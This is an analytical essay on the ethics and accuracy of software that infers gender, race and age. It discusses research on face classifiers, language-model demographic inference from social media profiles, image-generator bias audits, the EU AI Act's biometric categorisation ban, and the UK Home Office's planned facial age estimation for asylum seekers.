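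Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that nobody should use gender recognition to grant or refuse a service. They use this rule to answer the worry that a man might claim to be a woman to get some advantage, such as a discounted ticket, because without a benefit there is little reason to lie. Giggle, an Australian app for women only, used gender recognition software to check new members. According to the reports they cite, the software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a human reviewer later classified her as a man and blocked her. Under their rule, the app could not have used the software to screen members, even though it classified Tickle correctly.

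The proposal deals best with the harm of a lasting wrong label, because the user can change it. It does less about the initial insult, because a trans man still sees "woman" on the screen before he can correct it. It does little about consent, because the program guesses before the user has agreed and then treats five seconds without a response as agreement. The program also still bases its guess on the face, although it allows for correction because the face may mislead.

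Quaresmini and Zanotti raise the question of why the app doesn't simply ask users their gender. They concede that their design is slower and less automatic than ordinary gender recognition, but argue that fairness justifies this. That is a good answer to an engineer who wants speed, but a poor one to someone who would rather be asked without a guess first. Simply asking would take the user no longer and misgender nobody. Corrections could, with users' permission, supply better training data, but so could answers to a plain question. Quaresmini and Zanotti also accept that it may be unjust to make marginalised people do the correcting, and leave that problem for later work.

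### How an illegitimate label can yield a valid measurement

Dong and Wang accept these objections but still defend some studies that depend on predicted gender. They distinguish imputation, which is used only to describe or audit, from prediction in general, which is any inference of gender from other information, including a guess about a computer-generated face.

The same software can be used to predict gender or to impute it. A shop that shows a customer dresses because a camera labelled her female is predicting her gender. A researcher who uses the camera's labels to find out whether staff keep women waiting longer than men is imputing gender. All the objections still apply to imputation, but it may have a benefit to weigh against them.

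Dong and Wang then distinguish legitimacy from validity. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having other people recognise it. Such a label has no authority over the person and must never count as evidence against their own account, but it may still be permissible to use. Here they borrow from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that infringing a right always requires a justification and violates the right only when there is none.

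A measurement is valid if it captures what the researcher wants to measure. An oppressive state could classify a minority with perfect accuracy to persecute it, and its labels would be valid but illegitimate. Dong and Wang illustrate the possible combinations of validity and legitimacy with examples from employment.

| | More valid | Less valid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Self-reported gender, used to measure the pay gap | Self-reported gender, used to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
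| Illegitimate | Perceived gender guessed from online photographs, used to measure discrimination by online recruiters | The same guesses, used to measure the pay gap |

A study of online recruiters' bias needs the gender they perceive, as a study of CV screening does. The pay gap is a less clear case than the table makes it appear, because employers set pay partly according to how they perceive people, and self-reported gender would miss some of that effect.

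Dong and Wang use Serano's distinction between sexism against women and sexism against gender nonconformity to work out which disparities imputed gender can measure. A man who shouts at women in the street is reacting to how they look to him, and he may treat a non-binary person he takes for a woman the same way. For a study of street harassment, perceived gender is therefore closer to the cause than identity is. Trans women can be targets of both kinds of sexism, so a measurement of sexism against women may capture part of the sexism they face.

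An audit that compares people labelled as women with people labelled as men mostly misses sexism against gender nonconformity, which includes transphobia. Suppose an employer interviews half of the applicants who look conventionally like women or men, but only a fifth of those who don't. Suppose also that the nonconforming applicants make up 2% of each label. The interview rate is then 49.4% for both labels, so the audit would find no disparity, even though the employer interviews nonconforming applicants at less than half the rate of the others.

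Dong and Wang also argue that calling every imputation invalid would do its own harm. Opponents of anti-discrimination enforcement have used statistical objections for political ends, for instance against a US regulator's estimates of borrowers' race. If researchers rule out imputed data on principle, discrimination that can only be measured with such data stays hidden. This argument is a reason to judge each measurement on its merits, but it doesn't show that any particular one is sound. Critics of a bad estimate may be right whatever their motives.

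### Their conditions, applied to image generators and films

Dong and Wang require both a valid measurement and a benefit that no reasonable alternative could provide. A number that nobody will act on is not a benefit in itself, and they would reject even a perfectly accurate model if the question were trivial.

Researchers must also define gender as narrowly as the question allows. "The gender a recruiter would perceive from this CV" is a smaller claim about the applicant than "gender", and is easier to check. The inputs should suit that definition. Dong and Wang prefer clothing, hairstyle and make-up to facial structure, because people have more control over them and observers use them to judge gender. Researchers should report results only for groups, and calculate them from probabilities instead of assigning each person to a category. Where self-reported gender is available for part of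 the data, they can compare the results based on it with the inferred ones.

Programs that generate pictures from written descriptions come close to meeting all of these conditions. Researchers have found that the doctors and managers these programs generate disproportionately look like men, and the nurses and secretaries like women. A generated person has no gender identity, so a classifier cannot misgender them and researchers cannot ask them how they identify. The pictures show only perceived gender, and the result is a proportion over many pictures.

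Some harm remains, because the researchers still have to decide what looking like a woman means. One team avoided a direct classifier by clustering generated pictures by their similarity to reference images. Dong and Wang consider this somewhat better but doubt that anyone can interpret such clusters without predicting gender. Asking a sample of viewers what they see would fit the narrow definition more closely than either method, although the viewers would apply the same norms.

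Films are a harder case because actors are real people. Researchers have used face classifiers frame by frame to compare women's and men's screen time. The result is a total, and the right thing to measure is what the audience perceives. But the two studies that Dong and Wang examine rely chiefly on faces. In one of them, the researchers also applied an "androgynous" label both when people of several genders shared the screen and when the program's classification was uncertain, so the label provides no information about androgynous characters.

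Dong and Wang suggest identifying the actors instead and looking up their biographies or the descriptions of their characters, which is possible for most films. This replaces a guess about gender with face recognition of named individuals. Face recognition raises serious concerns about surveillance, though these are less pressing for actors whose names appear in the credits. The researcher would also have to decide whether the actor's gender or the character's matters, since the two can differ.

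A film researcher who measures the classifier's errors and publishes only totals has met some of the conditions, but not the one about alternatives. The case for using a gender classifier is stronger for old newsreels or crowd scenes, which have no cast list. Even then, the study would need a purpose important enough to justify labelling thousands of people who never agreed to it.

### Keyes's contradiction

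Keyes rejects automated gender recognition altogether. Some engineers have tried adding trans people to the training data, but the system still assigns people a gender without asking them. Being trans means holding that people's own knowledge determines their gender, whatever others have assumed. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system that defines people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms" and advises designers not to build or use one.

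Dong and Wang quote this passage to support their claim that gender prediction is illegitimate. But they disagree with Keyes about research. They think a study can record that viewers would take someone for a woman without claiming that the person is one. If that is right, such a study doesn't define anybody's gender, and the contradiction does not arise. They do not claim that this removes the harm, since even a carefully limited label can give other people's perceptions priority over a person's own account.

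Their reply seems logically sound. Keyes's argument refutes any claim to have discovered who is a woman, but a claim about what viewers perceive can be true regardless of how the people in the pictures describe themselves. This is clearest in an audit of image generators, because the people pictured don't exist and so have no account of themselves for the label to contradict.

Keyes has a stronger argument, based on what researchers do in practice. All 12 research teams in the 2018 review used a binary tool and wrote about gender as if it were binary, and none said what they meant by gender. Keyes suggests that the method narrows the questions researchers ask, since a tool that returns two labels gives them no reason to think about people who fit neither. Distinguishing perceived from self-identified gender doesn't protect anyone if researchers forget the distinction once they have the labels.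 Dong and Wang expect most uses of imputation to fail their conditions, and they criticise colleagues who mention the harm to trans people in a footnote and then carry on.

Most of those 12 teams were studying social networks, where they had other evidence of gender. Keyes recommends using the gender people state in their profiles, their pronouns, or words such as "enby", an informal term for a non-binary person. This would leave out everyone who states nothing, and those who state their gender may differ from the rest. But it would include people whom a binary classifier can only mislabel, and let researchers study how trans users are treated.

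Adding more labels to a face classifier would not be a safe way to study bias against trans people. Scheuerman and colleagues warn that software trained to recognise trans people could do them more harm than good, even if its designers only wanted to detect such bias. Studies of this bias will have to rely on people who choose to say that they are trans.

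## Race read from faces, profiles and posts

A social media profile may include a name, a short biography, posts and a picture, and large models that process both text and images can consider all of these together. Users seldom state their age, gender or race, so researchers who study opinions on X (formerly Twitter) often lack this information about the people whose posts they collect. Some of these researchers now hope that the models can infer it.

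### A test on 263 profiles

*Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's models guess age, gender and race. The researchers searched X for users who gave their age in birthday posts, with phrases such as "turning 25". They kept those who wrote mostly in English and seemed to live in the United States. The paper mentions 120 labelled profiles in one place, but its results cover 263. The researchers labelled 89 of these users white, 68 Black, 53 Hispanic, 28 Asian and 25 "Other".

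The model received more information about each user in five steps, starting with only the username and display name and ending with the profile picture. Birthday posts were left out so that the model couldn't get the age from them. It could answer "unknown" if the evidence was weak. The researchers used GPT-5 for the first four steps and the older GPT-4o for the last because, they said, GPT-5's programming interface did not accept images. The table shows how often the answers matched the researchers' labels.

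| Information given | Age group | Gender | Race | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 35% | 94% | 69% | 23% |
| Plus biography | 44% | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| Plus one post | 51% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| Plus two more posts | 52% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Plus profile picture | 58% | 98% | 85% | 49% |

Age was the hardest of the three to infer, partly because the model had to choose among six age groups. Given all the information, it chose the right group or an adjacent one 90% of the time. It could infer gender from names almost perfectly, but race less reliably, and it often confused Hispanic with white users. At the last step, it still mislabelled the race of about 39 of the 263 users. The improvement at that step may come from the picture, the change of model, or both.

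### Where the right answers came from

The age labels are the most trustworthy because they come from what users wrote about their own birthdays. For gender, the annotators used pronouns, first names and selfies. For race, they relied mainly on how the user looked in selfies, but also used cultural references or phrases such as "Latina mom". Two annotators reviewed each profile, and a third settled disagreements. If a user's gender or race was unclear, the team dropped that user and looked for another.

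The annotators and the model therefore used some of the same evidence. If both assume a user called Jennifer is a woman because of the name, they will agree even if the user is not. Similarly, adding the profile picture probably improved agreement on race partly because the annotators had also looked at selfies.

Dropping the unclear cases also made the test easier than ordinary use. If a fifth of users are hard to place, and the model classifies half of them and 85% of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is 78%. A researcher who relied on the 85% figure would underestimate the number of errors by about a third. The gender test had only two labels, like the classifiers in the earlier audits, and the team removed users with gender-neutral profiles.

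The benchmark shows that a general-purpose model can largely replace a trained annotator on profiles with clear cues. This is useful for studying how strangers react to a profile, such as whether users who appear to be Black receive more abuse. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the model's labels match what users would say about their own race. Newer models would probably score higher, but scores against the same labels would have the same limits.

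### Why race is an awkward label for images

Annotators on one team can agree with each other but disagree with another team that uses the same category names. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four face datasets that sort people into Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset to learn its way of assigning race, then had all four classifiers label the same faces. The classifier trained on the BFW dataset matched 90% of the labels in BFW but only 64% of those in another dataset, FairFace.

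Khan and Fu tested whether part of the disagreement arose because each dataset contains only a small sample of the world's faces. They split each dataset into three and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with each other more than the original four had, although each was trained on only a third as many faces. This suggests that the teams behind the datasets drew the racial boundaries in different places.

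The classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black and least about those labelled white. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces, and they tested the idea on small collections of faces from eight ethnic groups. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, agreement was 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, and 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians. Each collection had fewer than 50 faces, so the scores are rough, but the differences are large. An audit that reports one error rate for "Asian" faces could miss that a program works well for Koreans and badly for Filipinos.

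Dataset makers seldom explain their race categories. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, examined the documentation of 92 face image databases. Fifteen had a race label on every image, but the makers of only six of these described how the labels were assigned, and only three of the six also gave a source for the categories. One database had just two categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". The makers of another, which drew on public records, found 33 people whose recorded race differed between pictures. They used the race recorded for most of a person's pictures or judged by looking at the faces, and put some people whose race was hard to guess under "Other".

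The categories also change over time. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, recount how US censuses in the late 19th century counted "quadroons" and "octoroons", terms for supposed fractions of Black ancestry. Census interviewers decided a person's race until 1960, when the census began asking people to classify themselves. A 1977 federal standard listed Hispanic people as one of five groups. Its 1997 revision treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity separate from race and let people choose more than one race, which a dataset with one label per face cannot record.

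Hanna and colleagues divide self-identified and perceived race into narrower meanings that suit different questions. The table gives five of these meanings, from a scheme they adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

| Meaning of race | How researchers measure it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| How people describe themselves in their own words | Open question | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
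| The box people tick on a form | Question with fixed options | Population change, rates of disease |
| What others see at first glance | Observer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| What others conclude from accent, language or surname | Observer's judgement after an interaction | Discrimination in work and housing |
| What people think others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |

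Most of the race labels that Yang and colleagues used belong in the third row. But the researchers motivate their work with research on public opinion and political communication, which needs labels of the kind in the first row.

Researchers often don't know which meaning of race their data reflect. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a program for predicting reoffending gave high risk scores to Black and white defendants at different rates. The report became the best-known case in research on algorithmic fairness. Hanna and colleagues later asked one of its authors how the Florida county that supplied the data had classified defendants by race, and he didn't know.

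Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep using race because it affects people's lives, even though the categories are social inventions. They reject a proposal to replace racial categories with groups that an algorithm derives from patterns such as residential segregation. People would still read those groups as races, and where people live may be a poor guide to how courts or employers treat them.

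### Training on users' own statements

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators' impressions by using what people write about themselves. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, searched Twitter biographies for ten English words such as "Black", "Asian" and "Latina". They found 2.67 million users, many of whom were writing about something other than their race. They filtered out phrases such as "black sheep", lists of colours, plurals such as "white people" and words in quotation marks, which left 135,000 users whose accounts were still available. In a hand-checked sample of the biographies that passed every filter, 87% stated the user's race.

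People who state their race in a biography are not typical of Twitter users. In this dataset, 46% were Black and 42% white, whereas in a survey that asked users directly, 10% were Black and 81% white. The survey may also be unrepresentative, but the difference is too large to ignore. In each racial group in the dataset, 49% to 56% had switched on location tagging, compared with 33% of a random sample of a million users. About 60% of the dataset users' tweets mentioned another user, compared with 22% in the random sample, though automated accounts may explain part of that difference.

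The search terms also missed people who wrote "Colombian" or "Chinese-American", and the researchers left out Native Americans and people of more than one race. Only 5.6% of the people in the dataset were Hispanic. A model trained on this data may learn how people write when they want others to know their race, which Wood-Doughty and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate from how people of that race write in general.

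They tested their models against the survey, in which users had reported their race. On a test set with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian users, the best model was right 53% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It was trained on both biographies and paid annotators' labels. The same type of model trained only on the annotators' labels scored 44%. The best model labelled only about a quarter of the Hispanic users as Hispanic. It labelled slightly more of them as white, and also slightly more as Asian.

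One model trained only on annotators' labels scored 83% on the full survey sample, where labelling everyone white would have scored 81%. It recognised fewer than 1% of the Hispanic users.

GPT-5 matched 80% of race labels from names, biographies and posts, far more than the 53% here. Better technology probably explains much of the difference, but the tests were also unequal. Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared their models with users' own answers, while Yang and colleagues used annotators' impressions of people with clear profiles. These two figures don't show how much of the improvement would remain in a test on self-reported race.

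### The declared race of Brazilian politicians

Official declarations avoid the problem that only some people choose to mention their race. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians, each with a self-declared race or colour in the official election records. The benchmark tests whether software can match a face in a video to the right politician's portrait. The researchers use the declarations only to compare the software's accuracy between groups, and the software never predicts anyone's race.

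The researchers use the categories of the Brazilian census: white, black, yellow, indigenous and *parda*. About 45% of Brazilians chose *parda* in the 2022 census, more than any other category, yet the four-category datasets that Khan and Fu examined have no equivalent. They leave the word untranslated because "mixed-race" implies something about ancestry, while the Brazilian category depends on appearance and social perception, so two people of the same descent can legitimately declare different categories.

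The model found the right politician on the first attempt in almost all the clear and moderately difficult frames, but in only 19% of the hardest ones. Among these, it did best on white politicians and worst on those in the yellow and indigenous categories, with black and *parda* politicians in between. The researchers tested only one model, so others may show different gaps.

Every politician in the benchmark has a racial declaration, whereas Twitter users have to choose to write about race. But a politician's declaration can have consequences that an ordinary user's biography doesn't. Diano and colleagues warn that policies on electoral quotas and public funding may affect what politicians declare. Someone who could plausibly choose either white or *parda* has a reason to choose a category if it brings money or a place on the ballot.

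Such choices would mix the groups, which can shrink a measured disparity just as wrong labels do. The declarations would still be the right data for studying who benefits from the quotas, since the quotas are based on the declared category.

### Pictures of people who don't exist

As with gender, a race label on a face from an image generator cannot contradict anyone's self-description. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) audited Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. They wrote 150 prompts that each named an occupation, a place or a surname, such as "A person from Baltimore", and generated 100 images per prompt with each model. They had another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assign each face an apparent race and compared the totals with US census data.

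All three generators produced fewer faces that Gemini classified as Black than expected from the census figures. For occupations, Imagen also produced too many white faces. Overall, 31% of the faces from Flux and from Imagen would have to change category to match the census, compared with 45% of those from Stable Diffusion.

To check Gemini, two members of the team labelled 300 of the images. On the same kind of agreement scale that Khan and Fu used, they scored 0.79 with each other and an average of 0.72 with Gemini, but agreement among the three was only 0.46 for the Hispanic category. Most of the disputes were over whether a face was Hispanic or white, and a third were over whether it was Hispanic or Asian. Gemini tended to answer "Hispanic" where the two people answered "white", but the two people also disagreed with each other considerably.

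Imagen was the only generator that consistently produced too many Hispanic faces for prompts about places, but Gemini's bias could have created or enlarged that result. The same bias would make Imagen's excess of white faces look smaller than it did to the human reviewers, so that finding is more reliable.

Even with a better classifier, the audit could report a false mismatch, because the census records how people describe themselves and the audit records how faces look. Suppose a city is 60% white and 30% Hispanic, and a third of its Hispanic residents look white to the classifier. If a generator reproduced the city's faces perfectly, the classifier would label 70% of them white and 20% Hispanic, and the audit would report a 10% mismatch. Mucher and colleagues accept that apparent race has no true answer, especially for a generated face. Comparing the generators' pictures with photographs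 of real residents, labelled in the same way, would at least apply the same meaning of race to both.

The researchers also measured skin tone directly and found differences that the racial totals did not show. Stable Diffusion's racial totals were furthest from the census, but it produced the widest range of skin tones. The faces it generated that were classified as Black were also much darker on average than those from the other two generators.

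### What EU law prohibits

The law may rule out using some of these methods on real people. The European Union's *Article 5* (2024), part of its AI Act, bans systems that categorise people individually from biometric data, such as their faces, to work out their race, their religion or philosophical convictions, their politics, their sexuality or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban applies to anyone who sells or uses such a system. According to Freshfields, a law firm, it also covers inferring race from a voice. According to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, the ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

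The list omits gender and age, so the ban doesn't stop a company from selling a gender classifier. It also doesn't cover guesses based on names, biographies or the wording of posts, because these are not biometric data. A company could guess European users' race from their profile text without breaching the ban, though data protection law might forbid it. Guessing their race from the faces in their profile pictures could fall under the ban. The ban wouldn't cover an audit of generated faces, since it protects only "natural persons".

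The article exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*, part of the Act's explanatory text on ai-act-law.eu, gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which is much less sensitive than race. But the exemption is not limited to such traits, and it seems to let researchers label a lawfully collected face dataset by race to test a program for bias. It doesn't require them to explain their categories or ask the people pictured how they identify.

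## Age estimated by software: UK asylum claims and online age checks

Age has a true value in a way that gender and race do not. Someone born on 3 March 2009 was 17 on 1 June 2026, however old they looked. Testers can therefore compare a program's estimates with birth dates and measure its errors in years, without first deciding whose opinion counts as correct. Some studies of discrimination need perceived age instead, but most people who estimate age with software want the person's actual age.

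Few people see their age as something they can choose, so most of the harm from a wrong estimate comes from the decision based on it. That decision usually depends on whether the person has reached a particular birthday. A six-month error about a 17-year-old can therefore put a child in a hostel with adults, even though a ten-year error about a pensioner may have no consequences.

### An average error of three years

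Testers usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between estimated and true age. Suppose a program has a mean absolute error of 3 years, guesses too high as often as too low, and makes errors that follow a normal distribution. The standard deviation of its errors is then 3 × √(π/2), or about 3.76 years. Someone who has just turned 17 will pass as 18 if the program overestimates their age by at least a year, or 0.27 standard deviations, which happens about 40% of the time.

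Companies reduce such mistakes by setting a "challenge age" above the legal limit and asking anyone who seems younger than that age for other proof of age. The table shows the effect under the same assumptions, for people on their birthdays.

| Threshold | 16-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 19-year-olds who fail | 22-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 14% |
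| 21 | 9% | 14% | 70% | 40% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 94% | 79% |

A threshold of 25 stops nearly all the 16-year-olds, but it also turns away about four in five 22-year-olds. Only smaller errors in the age estimates would reduce both kinds of mistake at once, and they would have to be very small. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the age-check company Yoti reports an average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. With errors of that size, about 27% of 17-year-olds would still pass a threshold of 18.

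The example also assumes that the program is unbiased. If it overestimated everyone's age by a year, half of the 17-year-olds would pass a threshold of 18, and the number of 16-year-olds passing a threshold of 25 would double.

### What the US tests show

The main independent tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, updated until August 2025, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested 33 programs from 20 developers on about 11 million photographs from US visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The table shows some of their results. The average errors are for people aged 18 to 24, and the last column is for the immigration office photographs.

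| Developer | Average error, office photos | Average error, border photos | 17-year-olds estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.4% |
| Innovatrics | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.8% |
| Cognitec | 2.5 years | 3.1 years | 2.7% |
| Yoti | 3.3 years | 4.3 years | 6.7% |
| Jumio | 3.4 years | 5.6 years | 11.5% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 years | 5.7 years | 52.2% |

Average error is a poor guide to choosing a program. Innovatrics had a smaller average error than Cognitec but passed almost twice as many 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, because the number passed depends on how often a program greatly overestimates age.

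Some programs are much less accurate on poor images. Immigration staff took the office photographs with proper lighting and a plain background. Border officers used webcams, often photographing travellers at an angle or in poor light, and Jumio's average error was more than two years higher on those pictures than on the office photographs.

Most programs passed underage girls more often than underage boys, and *Gender Shades* found similarly unequal error in gender classifiers. Results also varied by region of birth, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Among 17-year-olds, with the threshold set at 25, Cognitec's program passed about 8% of girls born in East Africa and 4% of boys born in West Africa, compared with 0.6% of girls and no boys born in Eastern Europe. The African figures have margins of error of two or three percentage points.

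Software estimates age most accurately at the ages when faces change fastest. On visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate program was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

The programs are improving. The lowest average error on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and the gaps between groups were still shrinking among the newest programs. No program is best for everyone, because the rankings change with the ages, groups, image resolution and threshold that a buyer cares about, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*.

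### Online checks

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms that carry pornography or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to keep children out. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Ofcom accepts facial age estimation as one "highly effective" method, and POST lists Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans among the services that have used it.

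A high threshold suits these services because an adult who fails the check can prove their age in another way. Hanaoka and colleagues estimated the shares of minors let through and adults stopped at different thresholds, giving equal weight to each adult age from 18 to 71 and more weight to older teenagers than to younger ones. With Cognitec's program and good photographs, a threshold of 22 let through 3% of minors and stopped 8% of adults. A threshold of 25 let through 0.6% of minors and stopped 14% of adults, and a threshold of 31 stopped 26% of adults.

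Most adults lose a few minutes and some privacy, since they have to show an identity document to a website run by strangers. Adults who have no documents, or who don't want to link their name to a pornography site, may lose access to material they are entitled to see.

### Age guessed from writing and behaviour

Some services estimate age without a picture. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. If the system can't tell, the user gets the version meant for teenagers. As with a challenge age, an adult placed there by mistake can restore full access through an outside check, in this case by Persona, an identity-checking company.

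Programs that infer age from writing or habits often detect a person's stage of life instead. Someone who writes about exams and flatmates is probably young, but could be a 40-year-old who has gone back to university. A chatbot could mistake a teacher who spends every evening on maths worksheets for a pupil. It could also mistake a 17-year-old with a job and a baby for an adult, and this error is more worrying because she has no reason to report it.

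Age also becomes harder to estimate from writing as people get older. In a 2013 study of Dutch Twitter users, Nguyen and colleagues found that most changes in language happen at young ages, and that both people and software had trouble estimating the ages of older users. The difficulty remains with large models. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 could place only about half of the X users in the right age group without a picture.

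That may be good enough to choose a chatbot's default setting if the user can easily change it, but it would be much too weak as evidence against someone with no other way to prove their age.

### The Home Office plan

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to use facial age estimation at the border from 2027 on people who arrive without documents and say they are children. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* reports that the three-year contract is worth £322,000 and that Cognitec, a German company, supplies the software as a subcontractor.

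The UK Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide published on 29 May 2026, explains the plan. If immigration officers accept that someone is a child, they won't use the software. If they doubt that the person is a child, they have to make an initial age decision. They may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. Otherwise they treat the person as a child and refer them to a local authority, whose social workers often carry out a fuller assessment. The software would give the officers an estimate to compare with their own judgement, but the officers would still decide.

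The ministry mentions in the guide that shops often use a challenge age of 25 and that a similar margin could work at the border, but it does not commit to a number, which is the most important detail. It also sets no rule for cases where the officers and the software disagree.

If an estimate below 25 always sent the person to a local authority and a higher estimate changed nothing, the software could help some children whom officers had taken for adults, without causing any child to be treated as an adult. But if officers may also treat a high estimate as confirmation that someone is an adult, the software can make them more certain when they are wrong. According to the guide, the software will give front-line staff "greater confidence", which would help only when the staff are right.

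### What the Home Office has tested

The UK Home Office says in the guide that it has tested leading programs on people of different ethnicities and genders, but it gives none of the results. It relies on NIST's figures instead, and accepts that even the best programs are off by around 2.5 years near the boundary between 16 and 18.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025. According to its *Asylum by Algorithm*, the ministry had refused to release the evaluation, arguing that officials needed a "safe space" for debate. Officials had tested seven programs on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 of the people pictured had photographs from their first encounter with officers, when most disputes about age arise. Those photographs were routinely worse than later ones of the same people.

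On average, the best program judged 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, an error of that size would let about 8% of 17-year-olds pass a check set at 25, instead of 1.7%. In 2025, sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group among people whose age officials questioned.

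The evaluation may not have been about Cognitec, so Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for the version that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The program estimated more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over on webcam pictures from the US border, and more than a third on good office photographs. Random error alone can't explain the first figure, because the program overestimated the ages of more than two-thirds of these 16-year-olds by at least a year.

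Across all the image sets, the software classified more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults, compared with less than a quarter of Eastern Europeans. West Africans were about twice as likely as Eastern Europeans to pass wrongly at a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24. The ratio grows because hardly any Eastern Europeans pass at 24. The journalists present this as a drawback of higher thresholds, but a higher threshold still protects many more African children than it leaves at risk.

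Cognitec replied that its bias is low compared with other programs of similar accuracy, and that the causes are complex and often involve image quality. The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review its trials. In October 2026, the campaign group Foxglove complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the Home Secretary was refusing to publish the official assessments of the plan's impact.

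Even a full set of trials would not fully show how accurate the software is for asylum seekers who can't prove their age, because testers need people whose ages they know. Many of these asylum seekers have lived through hunger, illness and dangerous journeys that can make a face look older. The leaked evaluation noted that such stress appeared to affect accuracy, but officials could not separate its effect from that of the poor photographs.

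### How reliable the officers are

The government's best argument is that officials already guess age by looking, and often guess wrong. According to POST, officials initially judged the person to be an adult in 43% of 6,400 cases in the year to March 2026. Of those they judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% (at least 326 people) later turned out to be children.

The true share may be higher. Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reports that 1,885 people were judged to be adults in those six months, and only somewhat more than half of them had a full assessment. In an inspector's sample of earlier decisions, local authorities reassessed 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and found that 22 were children. That sample overstates the error rate because doubtful cases are the most likely to be reassessed.

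Officers can also misjudge age because of a person's height, which software that analyzes only faces would ignore. Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, describes a boy from central Africa who said he was 16. Border officials told him that he was too tall for that and that he was 26.

These figures show that the present system needs improving, but not that this software would improve it. To test that, researchers would have to compare officers who see an estimate with officers who don't, on the same people, and count how often each group takes children for adults and adults for children. The Home Office has published no such test. If hardship makes a boy's face look older, both the officers and the program may overestimate his age, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

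### The objections of refugee lawyers and campaigners

Much of the criticism concerns accuracy and bias. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* summarises the milder position of a coalition of refugee and children's organisations. The coalition accepts that the software could help with initial decisions, but only as advice and after independent testing. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer over their own judgement.

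Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, argues that the timing of the initial age decision would be a problem even if the estimates were better. Officers make this decision before anyone considers the asylum claim and usually before the person has spoken to a lawyer, and it determines whether the person enters the adult or child system. Anyone they classify as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may be detained, and loses protections such as having a responsible adult present at interviews. Jha adds that by calling the software "assistive", the government keeps it outside most of the rules for high-risk AI.

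The Home Office can correctly answer that officers make this early decision anyway, but that makes the route for correcting mistakes more important. The initial decision cannot be appealed. It can be challenged only through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy of judging age by appearance in a case brought by an Eritrean asylum seeker. It held that people should deal with errors by challenging individual decisions. A teenager who has just got off a small boat and has no lawyer is badly placed to bring such a challenge.

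### The alternatives and what they cost

A reliable birth certificate or passport would settle most cases, but many people arrive without one and some don't know their own date of birth. The government considered bone X-rays and MRI scans, which can't give an exact age either, but dropped them as slower and much more expensive than software.

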